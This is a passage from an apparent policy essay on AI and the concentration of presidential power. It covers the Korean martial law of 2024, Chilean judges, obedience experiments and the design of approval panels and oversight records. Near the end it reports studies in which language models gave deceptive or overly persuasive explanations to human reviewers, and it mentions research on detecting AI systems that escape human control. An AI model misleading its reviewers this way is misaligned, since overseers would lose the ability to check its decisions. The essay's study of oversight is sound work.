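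Goldsmith also points out that presidents learn from debates inside government and may prefer to delegate to a trusted expert. But the experts could have their own oracles, and Rozenshtein thinks this too would strengthen central control. Goldsmith's strongest practical objection is that the US government may lack the competence to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepts this for the whole government but not for narrow tasks. A model could already score every asylum application, and a president could tune it to reject or accept nearly all of them. He argues that even a 10 percent increase in a president's power would matter a great deal, which is much easier to defend than the claim that an oracle would decide everything.

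### One person for voters to blame

Goldsmith finally asks why any of this is bad, since voters elect the president and nobody elects the bureaucracy. This is also the main argument in *Slaughter*, and it is a serious one. If a president controls everything the executive does, voters know whom to blame when an AI system arrests innocent people. If ten protected officials approved the arrests, each can blame the other nine, and the president can blame all ten. Hamilton likewise complained that when an executive has several heads, it becomes impossible to tell who deserves punishment.

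Protected officials are not necessarily neutral either. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, recounts that Humphrey owed his post less to expertise than to party loyalty, and perhaps to ties with lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. Officials whom a president cannot dismiss may also pay more attention to the members of Congress who control their budgets. Elena Kagan, one of the dissenting justices, wrote as a scholar in 2001 that shielding agencies from the president tends to increase Congress's power over them. If a protected official wrongly blocks the defence against a cyberattack, voters cannot remove her or elect somebody to do it. Slaughter argued that Congress may protect officials where this is reasonable, but the majority saw no limit in that test, which might let Congress take most of the Justice Department out of the president's control.

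Sotomayor replies that a government needs stability when power changes hands and impartial judgment in some decisions, as well as responsibility to the president. The nineteenth-century justice Joseph Story feared that an unlimited power of dismissal would turn officials into the president's "mere tools and creatures" and keep honourable people out of public service. Sotomayor adds that presidents always had influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss members for misconduct, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. She thinks Congress and the president should settle these trade-offs because voters can punish them, unlike judges, for a bad choice.

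Congress gave the commissions power to write rules and judge disputes, assuming that no president would control them. Gorsuch worries that, after the ruling, a president could direct one agency to investigate a company he dislikes, another to outlaw its business practices and a third to judge it. Gorsuch writes that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing".

The argument from elections is persuasive for ordinary policy but much weaker for a small number of orders, such as arresting the opposition or using troops against an elected parliament. If a president wants different rules on mergers or wetlands, officials he cannot dismiss who refuse are frustrating the voters who chose him. But voters can hold a president responsible only if they learn what he did and can still vote him out, and orders like those arrests threaten both. A president in his final term does not face re-election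 anyway. A veto confined to such orders would take little from voters and protect their power to remove him. The Constitution may not allow Congress to give that veto to executive officials, so someone else may have to hold it.

### Checks outside the president's reach

Congress can create bodies that the president does not control, but their powers are limited. According to *Slaughter*, such bodies may investigate and inform, but suing someone to enforce the law is executive work. Congress also may not reserve for itself a veto over individual executive decisions. It wrote nearly 300 such vetoes into law over 50 years before the Supreme Court rejected them in 1983. A congressional AI office could therefore inspect a system and publish its findings, but probably could not approve or refuse an arrest plan. Even this independence is disputed. The government has fought in court to remove Shira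 Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress, though the Supreme Court let her stay in office during the case.

Congress's real power is its control over funding and authorisation. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require congressional authorisation before the government deploys highly capable AI systems, and limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless renewed. A president would probably veto such laws, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch describes the same obstacle to taking back any power that Congress has already handed over. Expiry dates avoid this obstacle, because if authorisation and funding for an AI system lapse each year, either chamber can end them by doing nothing. To use this power well, Congress would need its own technical staff and a legal right to the system's records. It would still be too slow to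 stop a single operation.

Courts can stop a single operation, and their judges have the most secure posts in the country. But they usually act only after someone sues, which may be after the arrests. A stronger rule would require a judge to approve an AI-planned mass arrest before it began, as judges already do for search warrants. The judge would need enough time, experts who do not work for the executive, and the power to order the system switched off. Assigning cases at random among many judges would keep the government from choosing a friendly one. The main weakness is that judges may defer to the president. Rozenshtein notes that courts have usually accepted what presidents claimed in emergencies, including to justify the internment of Japanese Americans, although they have sometimes refused. He also warns that secrecy may keep courts from learning what a system did.

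A president cannot dismiss state governors or simply command state police. A state can refuse to lend its police to a federal operation, and it can often withhold driving licence photographs or other data that a federal AI system needs. This gives dozens of separately elected governments something like a veto, unless federal agents can do the work or the system already has the data. Congress could try to give state officials a formal veto, but the courts might reject it. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made local police check gun buyers for a federal programme, partly because the president had no real control over those officers. States are therefore a stronger check if they keep control of their police and data than if they rely on a formal right to object.

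## Loyalty to the institution and the decision to refuse

A secure post makes refusing less risky, but an official also needs a reason to refuse, and that depends largely on what she is loyal to. A judge whom the president cannot dismiss may still approve his mass arrests, because she agrees with them or thinks that national security is not her business. A colonel sometimes refuses even though he risks his career and possibly prison.

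Suppose a president orders soldiers to seize the election commission's servers without a warrant. An officer loyal to the president obeys because the president gave the order. An officer loyal to the army wants to know whether the generals support the raid and whether it would disgrace them. An officer loyal to the law refuses, even if the president and all the generals want the raid.

Institutional loyalty is loyalty to the law and purpose of an office. It is easy to mistake for loyalty to the organisation, meaning its people, reputation and budget. Either can make an officer resist a president who misuses the army, but the two lead to opposite choices when the army itself wants to break the law.

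### Oaths, training, promotion and liability

An oath specifies whom or what an official promises to serve. American military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath does not mention the president. From August 1934 German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name, and some officers later cited that oath as their reason for not joining the resistance. Many of them had earlier sworn loyalty to the republic that Hitler destroyed, so an oath probably reinforces loyalty more than it creates it.

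Professional training gives an official a standard she learned before the order arrived. Through it she also gains colleagues whose opinion matters to her and who may not work for the same boss. A military lawyer can also practise law elsewhere, so she loses less if the army dismisses her.

Officers who hope for promotion try to please whoever grants it. If boards of senior officers, rather than the president, decide promotions, colonels have a reason to be loyal to the organisation but not necessarily to the law.

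Criminal liability for obeying unlawful orders gives people a reason to refuse them. Germany's Soldiers Act of 1956 forbids a soldier to carry out an order if doing so would be a crime. But courts can usually punish obedience only after the leader has fallen, so the threat is weakest when he looks likely to win. Liability can also backfire, because officers who have already committed a crime for him have a strong reason to keep him in power.

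### Seoul, 3 December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television, although the country was not at war and faced no comparable emergency. Yoon accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing his government. His decree banned the activities of parliament and of political parties. About 1,500 troops took part by the defence ministry's count (The Korea Times, 2025), hundreds of them at the Assembly and others at the National Election Commission. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to keep them from voting.

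Yoon had already changed who would receive the orders. When he brought up the idea of martial law at a dinner that March, his defence minister reportedly objected. By September, Kim Yong-hyun, who had known Yoon since high school and supported the plan, held the post. Prosecutors also suspect Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, of keeping a blacklist to fill top posts with officers sympathetic to martial law. Yeo has refused to testify about it, according to Financial News (2026).

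The law required the cabinet to deliberate before Yoon declared martial law. He called 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several later testified that he only told them what he had decided. He called the other nine too late or not at all (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The declaration also lacked the required signatures from the prime minister and other ministers, but the troops still set out.

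Five senior commanders obeyed. A Seoul court later found that Yeo had discussed the plan with Yoon and Kim several times and had written a memo that included the arrest of 14 prominent people. The day before, Lee Jin-woo, who commanded the capital's defences, had written down a way to seal off the Assembly. The evidence did not show that Park An-su, the army chief of staff, had helped with the preparations, yet he issued the decree and asked the police to close the Assembly. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년* (최, 2026) sets out the court's reasons, which also credit Park with forbidding stun guns and blank rounds.

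Further down the chain of command, several officers refused or stalled. Helicopters carrying special forces needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang turned down the first request at 22:46 and refused twice more, because nobody would say clearly what the flight was for. In *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, Won (2025) credits him with delaying the helicopters by 40 minutes, which gave legislators time to reach the National Assembly.

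Soldiers then broke windows and got in. Yoon told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, and he gave Lee a similar order. Lee testified that he thought the order was "not normal", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee*, but the court found that he passed it on. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who served under Lee, told troops on their way to the Assembly to wait on the far side of a bridge.

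Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki of the special forces had orders to remove legislators and disperse the crowd, but his men did neither. He later told the court, with Yoon present, "I do not pledge loyalty to individuals," a remark Yoon had made famous in 2013 as a prosecutor in a dispute with his superiors. In The Asia Business Daily's *Martial Law Officers Tell Yoon* (2025), Kim says he would rather be punished for insubordination than carry out the order, and that he is loyal to an organisation that gave him the task of protecting the nation and its people. Because he saw the army's purpose this way, his loyalty to it protected parliament.

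Military lawyers refused on explicitly legal grounds. When Yeo ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues objected because nobody had specified a crime that could justify a search. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young advised the army's 1st Corps that martial law was unconstitutional. Won reports that this corps sent no troops, while others did.

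Some officials obeyed one order and ignored another. Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, blockaded the Assembly but did not help arrest legislators or trace the people on a list he had received. Yoon himself called Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, and asked him to support the arrests. Hong did nothing because the request made no sense to him.

Most of these accounts date from after Yoon failed, when everyone involved had reason to remember having doubts. Some of the hesitation may have been confusion, or a guess that Yoon would lose. Argentina's judges turned against governments that looked weak, and Korean officers could have done the same once crowds had gathered. Kim Moon-sang's first refusal is hard to explain this way, because it came 19 minutes after the declaration, when nobody could know how the night would end. He was applying a rule that flights need a stated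 purpose, and may not have been taking a stand against martial law.

### What parliament and the courts did

Police kept some legislators out, and others climbed the walls. At 01:02 the 190 who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew soon afterwards, and Yoon lifted the decree at about 04:30. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him from office.

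The Constitutional Court had to decide whether to remove Yoon. Removal needed six votes from the eight sitting justices, so three dissents would have kept him in office. Hong (2025) reports in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that none dissented. Yoon or his party had appointed some of the eight, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. The ruling of 4 April 2025, translated in *SPECIAL NOTE*, attributes the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

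| Who | Did Yoon or his government choose them? | Could he dismiss or punish them? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet members | Yes | Yes | Heard his decision and did not stop it |
| Five senior commanders | Yes | Yes | Sent troops or helped to direct them |
| Field officers and military lawyers | Not for this operation | Yes | Some refused or delayed, others obeyed |
| Legislators | No, voters did | No | Voted to end martial law |
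| Constitutional Court justices | Some of them | No | Removed him unanimously |

Yoon could not dismiss the legislators, whom voters had elected, or the justices, some of whom he or his party had appointed. Both groups also had the legal power to make binding decisions. But the legislators needed time to assemble, and they got some of that time from officers who were not protected from dismissal. Those officers were loyal to something other than Yoon, knew first-hand what he wanted, and controlled a bridge, a doorway or a stretch of airspace. Enough of them used that control, though a slightly different set of colonels might not have.

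The trials have since made obedience riskier. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate. On 4 December an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports.

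The five commanders received prison terms in September 2026 ranging from nine years for Kwak to 18 for Yeo, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The court thought Kwak had taken the leading part in trying to block the vote, but it gave him the shortest term because he had told investigators the truth from early on. Lee's troops had used no direct force at the Assembly, but the court attributed that largely to passive soldiers and resisting citizens and still gave him 15 years.

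Courts also punished lower-ranking officers. In August a colonel who led a special forces unit was sentenced to 12 years in prison and a brigade commander to ten, according to 윤 (2026), in *내란 도모 못하도록 경종 울려야”… 법원, ‘계엄 가담’ 김현태 징역 12년 선고*. The police chief lost his post despite his partial refusal. The Constitutional Court removed him in December 2025 for obstructing parliament, according to Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025).

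Korean law still requires soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders and gives them no explicit right to refuse unlawful ones. In June 2026 the defence ministry was working on such a right, according to 김 (2026), *軍명령 거부절차 마련 검토…우선 이의제기→위법시 거부 가능*. Under its plan, soldiers would first object, which would trigger an assessment of whether the order was lawful, and could then refuse in certain cases. Only two hours and 35 minutes passed between Yoon's declaration of martial law and the vote against it. An objection would have been enough that night, but only if it suspended the order during the assessment.

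### Chile's protected judges

Chile was the opposite case, where judges had secure posts but hardly ever refused. After Pinochet and the other commanders seized power in September 1973, they closed Congress but left the Supreme Court in place. Its judges had trained and risen under elected governments. Even so, between 1973 and 1983 the courts granted only ten of the more than 5,400 petitions that human rights lawyers filed for people the regime had detained. The Supreme Court also gave up its power to review the military tribunals that were sentencing civilians.

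In *Judges beyond Politics in Democracy and Dictatorship* (2007), the political scientist Lisa Hilbink looks for the reason inside the judiciary. The Supreme Court supervised and disciplined lower judges and strongly influenced their promotion. This kept politicians out of judges' careers, but ambitious judges had to please a small, conservative group of seniors. The profession taught its members that law and politics were separate, so a judge who granted a detained socialist's petition seemed to be taking sides, while one who rejected it seemed neutral.

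In 1986 the appeals judge Carlos Cerda charged dozens of people, most of them from the armed forces and police, over the disappearance of Communist leaders ten years earlier. The Supreme Court ordered him to close the case under the regime's amnesty law. When he refused, the court itself suspended him, so his protection from politicians did not help him.

Sympathy for the regime and fear of it must explain part of the judges' record, since the Supreme Court's president publicly welcomed the coup and everybody knew what the army was doing to its opponents. Hilbink's argument accounts better for the judges who did not sympathize with the regime and still deferred to it. It also suggests that professional neutrality is less reliable than it looks in the Korean case. Korea's military lawyers thought neutrality meant that the army must not serve one party, whereas Chile's judges thought it meant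 that they must not obstruct the army. An appointing body that wants officials like the Korean lawyers could ask candidates how they would handle a specific unlawful order, since both kinds of official will say that they respect the law.

### What happens when somebody else refuses

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, measured how much other people's refusals matter. Participants in his experiments believed they were giving a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks as part of a study of learning. The man was an actor and got no shocks. In the version Milgram used for comparison, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts when the experimenter told them to.

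In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), Milgram reported a variation in which each participant worked with two actors posing as fellow "teachers". One actor refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only four of 40 participants then went to the end, so full obedience fell from 65 to 10 percent.

Milgram suggested several reasons for the drop. The participants learned that they could refuse and that other people also thought the shocks were wrong. They also saw that nothing much happened to the two who stopped. That last reason matters for officials because a leader can teach them the opposite by punishing the first refuser in front of everyone else.

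In another of Milgram's variations, where someone else pressed the switch and the participant only helped with the test, 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. Giving each of ten officials a small part in an operation may therefore make refusal less likely, because none of them feels that the decision is theirs. In a variation where two experimenters openly disagreed about whether to continue, none of the 20 participants went on to the maximum shock. Korean troops were in a similar position after the Assembly's vote, when parliament and the president wanted opposite things.

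Later work supports some of this. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that group pressure to disobey was among the factors that lowered obedience. But *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) found little effect from a single refuser. Burger stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons and recorded who was ready to continue. Of the 40 people who worked alone, 70 percent were ready, compared with 63 percent of the 30 who had just watched someone else refuse. The difference is too small to rule out chance. The actor who refused stopped at 90 volts, before the victim had demanded to be let out, so the refusal may have looked like squeamishness. One example may also not be enough.

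Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder, and that many participants suspected the shocks were fake. Those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, though the participants in every condition were strangers with no career to lose.

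In Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure, a participant sat among actors and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but on most rounds all the actors gave the same wrong one. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports that 123 college students went along with the wrong answer 37 percent of the time, whereas people judging alone almost never made a mistake. Participants made only about a quarter as many errors if one actor gave the right answer. Most participants also resisted the majority when one actor disagreed with it by choosing an even worse line. The benefit of having an ally largely disappeared if the ally joined the majority halfway through.

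Asch's main result has replicated in some studies but not others. Perrin and Spencer found one conforming answer in 396 trials with British science and engineering students in 1980. In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader found a conformity rate of 33 percent among 210 people in Switzerland, close to Asch's. Paying participants for correct answers lowered the rate to 25 percent.

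### Refusing when others are expected to refuse

An official may want to refuse and still sign because she expects to be alone. In the earlier example, refusing alone raised an official's chance of dismissal by 80 percentage points and so cost her $240,000 on average, while she would give up at most $100,000 to avoid signing. Suppose the rise is only 20 points if at least four colleagues also refuse, because the president cannot easily replace half the panel at once. Her cost is then $60,000. If x is the probability she gives to four others refusing, she refuses when

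240,000 − 180,000x < 100,000

which means x must be above about 0.78. If all ten officials are like her, two outcomes are stable. When everyone expects the others to sign, everyone signs, and when everyone expects the others to refuse, everyone refuses. The same ten people, with the same consciences and legal protections, can end up in either.

Small differences between people can decide whether one refusal leads to others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a group of ten officers, suppose the first refuses whatever happens, the second refuses once one other has, the third once two have, and so on. If each can see the others, all ten refuse. If the second officer instead waits for two refusals, only the first refuses. An observer would conclude that the first group was brave and the second obedient, although the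 groups differ by only one officer.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, interviewed by Filan in *46*, summarises Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. People who plan coups exploit this. One common tactic is to gather the senior officers, announce that all of them support the coup, and wait. Each officer hears nobody object and concludes that the others agree. Capturing a radio station has the same purpose. A minority can win this way even if most of the army would prefer the old government, as long as the majority does not know that it is a majority.

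### Judging separately and refusing together

Gatekeepers who cannot talk to each other are easy to isolate, so a panel needs some way to communicate. But the earlier arithmetic seems to support keeping gatekeepers apart, because linked decisions protect less than separate ones. Which is better depends on how many refusals it takes to stop the order.

If each of the ten officials with separate principals refuses with probability 0.12, the chance that at least one refuses is 0.72. If talking made each of them brave enough to refuse half the time, but also made them always act together, the chance of a stop would fall to 0.50 when a single refusal is enough. When six of ten approvals are enough to proceed, it would rise from 0.004 to 0.50. Communication therefore helps most when stopping an order takes many refusals, as it does when a leader can send another battalion. It also helps when one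 refusal is formally enough but the president would quickly dismiss whoever made it.

A panel can get much of both advantages by having each member write down a decision and reasons before seeing anyone else's. A clerk who does not work for the president then reveals all the answers at once, and the members discuss them. Writing first keeps a confident first speaker from leading the rest, and it stops anyone from announcing that everyone agrees and taking silence as confirmation. The discussion lets a lone refuser explain something the others missed, and it helps members with doubts learn that others share them.

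Discussion can also wear a refuser down. A panel could let members change an approval to a refusal immediately but make them wait a day to change a refusal to an approval, which would cause a delay when the refusal was a mistake. The members also need a channel that the president's staff cannot read or shut down. This was simpler for the seven lawyers in Korean military counterintelligence, who worked in one office and could object as a group.

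### When the organisation serves itself

Officers who can coordinate a refusal can also coordinate a coup, as a group of South Korean officers did in December 1979. Their leader, Chun Doo-hwan, ran the agency that later became Yeo's counterintelligence command. He also led Hanahoe, a secret club of military academy graduates who were loyal to each other and helped each other into good posts. His allies arrested the army's chief of staff and took control of the armed forces, and the civilian president could not stop them. In May 1980 Chun extended martial law to the whole country, and soldiers killed many civilians who rose against it in the city of Gwangju.

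Courts convicted Chun in 1996, and the government pardoned him the next year. Officers deciding what to do in 2024 therefore knew that obeying could send them to prison, but that they might be released early.

An organisation can concentrate power without a coup. If all ten people who approve AI operations come from one security agency, they may well refuse a president who wants to arrest their colleagues. They have less reason to refuse an operation that gives the agency more staff and data, and less reason to let anyone investigate it. They are independent of the president, but the public then depends on ten people who all serve the agency instead of ten who all serve the president.

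Passivity is also a weaker defence than the events in Seoul suggest. Yoon needed soldiers to act, so their reluctance hurt him. Davidson points out that a coup can succeed with a tenth of the armed forces if the rest do nothing. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the Korean commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. AI systems that do not refuse could supply the willing tenth that Yoon lacked.

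A government can limit the danger of gatekeepers taking power themselves by giving them a veto and no other authority. Colonel Kim Moon-sang could keep helicopters out of Seoul's airspace, but he could not have used that authority to govern the country. A general who can veto operations and also commands a division has the means to replace a president as well as stop him. Panels that approve the use of force should therefore include people who command nobody. These people should come from several professions whose members do not depend on one another for promotion.

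## What officials can see of the facts and of the AI system's reasoning

People who command nobody are poorly placed to stage a coup, but they know less about an operation than the people who planned it. A judge or a doctor on an approval panel learns about a wave of arrests from a file that somebody else compiled. If the president's staff compiled it, they may get the panelist's signature by leaving facts out, without threatening her or appealing to her loyalty.

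Suppose the prosecutor from the earlier example receives a list of 2,000 terrorism suspects, each with a risk score and a paragraph of reasons. To judge the list, she needs the facts about these people, time to consider them, the system's reasons for the scores, and advice from someone the president does not control.

### Facts, time, reasons and advice

Without the facts, she may misunderstand what she is approving. The list might not show that 140 of the suspects are opposition candidates. She couldn't notice this from summaries alone, so she needs to search the police reports and other source records herself. Gaps are more dangerous when a file looks complete, because the official has no sign that anything is missing. The Korean colonel who turned back the helicopters knew that nobody had told him what the flight was for, and that was reason enough to refuse.

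At two and a half minutes per file, the prosecutor would need 83 hours to read her list. Without that time, she has to trust the scores. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops where faculty and students faced this problem on a small scale. They had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

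A random sample would help her. If 5 percent of the names are there for political reasons, 60 randomly chosen files will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, and she could read 60 files carefully in a day or two. But if the president has added only ten opponents to the list, a sample of that size will include any of them only 26 percent of the time. She should also look up every legislator, candidate, judge and journalist on the list. A database search can find them in seconds.

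Time pressure is worse when somebody else has already narrowed the choices. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to respond to each. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. Those with one option made better choices in the first nine emergencies, because the system always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and those with one option felt less responsible for it. They also felt less well informed. Everyone could reject all the options but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. A panel that sees a single plan is in a similar position, because rejecting it can look like doing nothing about terrorism.

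If a prosecutor can't see the AI system's reasoning, she can't tell whether a suspect scored 0.9 for buying explosives or for attending a rally. She then has to accept all the high scores or refuse them all, and if she refuses, she may block arrests that would have saved lives.

Independent advice matters because she may have all of this material and still not understand it. If a ministry engineer tells her that nobody can recalculate the scores without the data on party membership, she needs another engineer to say whether that is true. Questioning the AI system is a poor substitute. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes management consultants who tried to check a language model's business recommendations. The model responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and with large amounts of unrequested analysis.

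An official who lacks these things may be worse than no official. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility but have no real ability to prevent harm. This illusion is useful to a president, who can tell the public that ten respected people approved the arrests.

### An opaque system inside official secrecy

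Access is hardest to get in national security, where a panel would matter most. In *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks (2025) explains that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes but usually the least visible to the public, because so much is classified and the executive is hard to oversee. Agencies now use AI systems inside this black box of secrecy, and the systems form a second black box because even the people who built them may be unable to explain the systems' decisions.

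Official secrecy and the opacity of AI systems each have partial remedies, but these tend to fail when a system is both secret and opaque. Legislators who are allowed to see secrets can normally question the official who made a decision, but an official who followed an AI system may not know why it chose a target. Outside researchers can learn a good deal about an opaque system by testing it, but they can't test one they aren't allowed to know about. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel's (2025) review of the book, notes that agencies do most of their work with AI in classified settings.

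Panel members would work inside the outer box, but they would need permission to enter. In the United States the president controls security clearances for executive officials, so he could shut out a member without dismissing her by withdrawing her clearance. Federal judges and members of Congress can see secrets without a clearance because of their office, but their staff and technical experts usually need one. A law that creates a panel should therefore protect access for its members and the experts they choose, at least until a court has reviewed any decision to withdraw it.

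The ministry may not have all the records either. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems that escape human control. They concluded that many of the most revealing traces, such as internal records of how people and programs use a model, belong to private companies. A panel's right to see the ministry's files does not cover these records unless the contract with the supplier includes them.

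### Logs, instructions and rejected alternatives

Three kinds of record would show the prosecutor most of what she needs. Logs record which data the system read, which version of it ran, and who changed a setting. They might show that someone lowered the threshold for arrest from 0.9 to 0.6 the night before. The instructions show what people asked the system to do, for example to treat attendance at opposition rallies as a sign of danger. A record of the alternatives the system rejected shows what else was possible, such as calling people in for questioning, and whom the system examined but left off the list.

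This last record can expose a political operation even when there is real evidence against every name on the list. Suppose the system found equally strong evidence against 300 government supporters, and a filter removed them from the list. Every paragraph the prosecutor reads might be accurate, and she would have no reason to object until she saw who had been removed.

Several institutions in the United States can already demand records, though each faces different obstacles.

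| Who asks | How they get records | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | A legal right to their agency's records, without suing | The president can dismiss them, and the defence secretary can halt some inquiries on national security grounds |
| Courts | An order in a case before them, if necessary to show the material to the judge in private | Somebody has to sue first, and the government can claim that the evidence is a state secret |
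| Congress | Subpoenas, hearings and conditions on funding | The majority may not want to ask, and the president can claim executive privilege |

Inspectors are best placed to read logs, because they work inside the agency and can return regularly. Courts can force the government to answer a precise question, such as what the system was told about a particular person. Legislators can ask about a whole programme and refuse to fund it if they get no answer. But all three usually review an operation afterwards, and only the panel would see the records before the arrests.

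A court's power to demand evidence is also weaker than it looks, because judges may accept a claim of secrecy without checking it. In 1948 an American bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia and killed nine people. Three widows sued and asked for the accident report. The government refused to hand it over, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal although no judge had read the report. A victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It showed that the Air Force had failed to make a change meant to prevent engine fires, and it contained little about the secret equipment. If a judge defers in the same way to a secrecy claim about an AI system, the ruling might protect a real secret or only spare someone embarrassment.

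Officials can't use these powers to get a record that doesn't exist, so the law has to require in advance that logs, instructions and rejected options be kept. A copy should go to a court or another body outside the ministry so that no one can quietly edit the record. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", and South Korea has introduced similar requirements, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*. An explanation given after an arrest may help the arrested person in court, but it comes too late to help the panel.

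### Human review before and after written explanations

Governments began to require human review of their algorithms before anyone had shown that such review worked. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Others required more. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition.

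Green concluded that most research showed people could not reliably do what these policies asked. The policies therefore gave a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers pass the blame to junior staff. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its planned human oversight works and win approval after public review. Michigan's experience with fraud findings suggests that human review can still be worth having.

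The algorithms in Green's survey mostly produced scores or classifications. Language models can also write out reasons in fluent prose, which many people hoped would make review easier. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a field experiment at Harvard Business School and other institutions. Their 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real proposals in a competition for projects to make healthcare fairer, with a timer set to two and a half minutes for each proposal. They worked alone on some proposals and saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject on others, either by itself or with written reasons.

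Evaluators who worked alone reached the same decision as the model 54 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 73 percent when they saw only its recommendation and to 75 percent when they also saw its reasons. The reasons therefore seem to have added little to agreement.

The effect was larger than average when the model recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds. People working alone rejected these proposals 24 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for people who saw the bare recommendation and about 56 percent for those who also saw reasons. Reasons made no clear difference when the model's objection was factual, and they influenced experts as much as everyone else. Judging whether a protester is dangerous is much more like the subjective cases, so a prosecutor's experience may not stop the model's reasons from swaying her.

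Accounts of the experiment agree that adding reasons to a recommendation made people more compliant without improving their choices, but they differ on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice. In the earlier account, evaluators who saw recommendations without reasons made better choices, judged by outside ratings of the proposals, than those who saw reasons or worked alone. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later account, reports that people with either kind of AI advice did better than people without it, but that reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a revised version in which the reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have passed.

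### Why an explanation can increase deference

An explanation changes the question a reviewer asks. If the prosecutor sees only a name and a file, she has to decide whether the person is dangerous, so she looks for evidence on both sides. Once she has a paragraph of reasons, she can ask the easier question of whether the paragraph makes sense, and a well-written one usually does. Lane and colleagues attribute much of the extra agreement to how persuasive and coherent the model's reasons were, but a model can also write coherent reasons for a wrong answer.

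Deceptive AI explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), which collected 11,780 judgments from 589 people about true and false information. In most experiments on human review, nobody is trying to mislead the reviewer. But a president who controls the system that explains the arrests could have it write whatever is most likely to get ten signatures.

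Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and participants tended to accept the AI's answer instead. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos explains that people engage more with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. A prosecutor can check a claim in a minute if the AI system cites page 14 of a phone record, but a paragraph about a "pattern of suspicious associations" could take her a week to verify, so she will probably believe it or give up.

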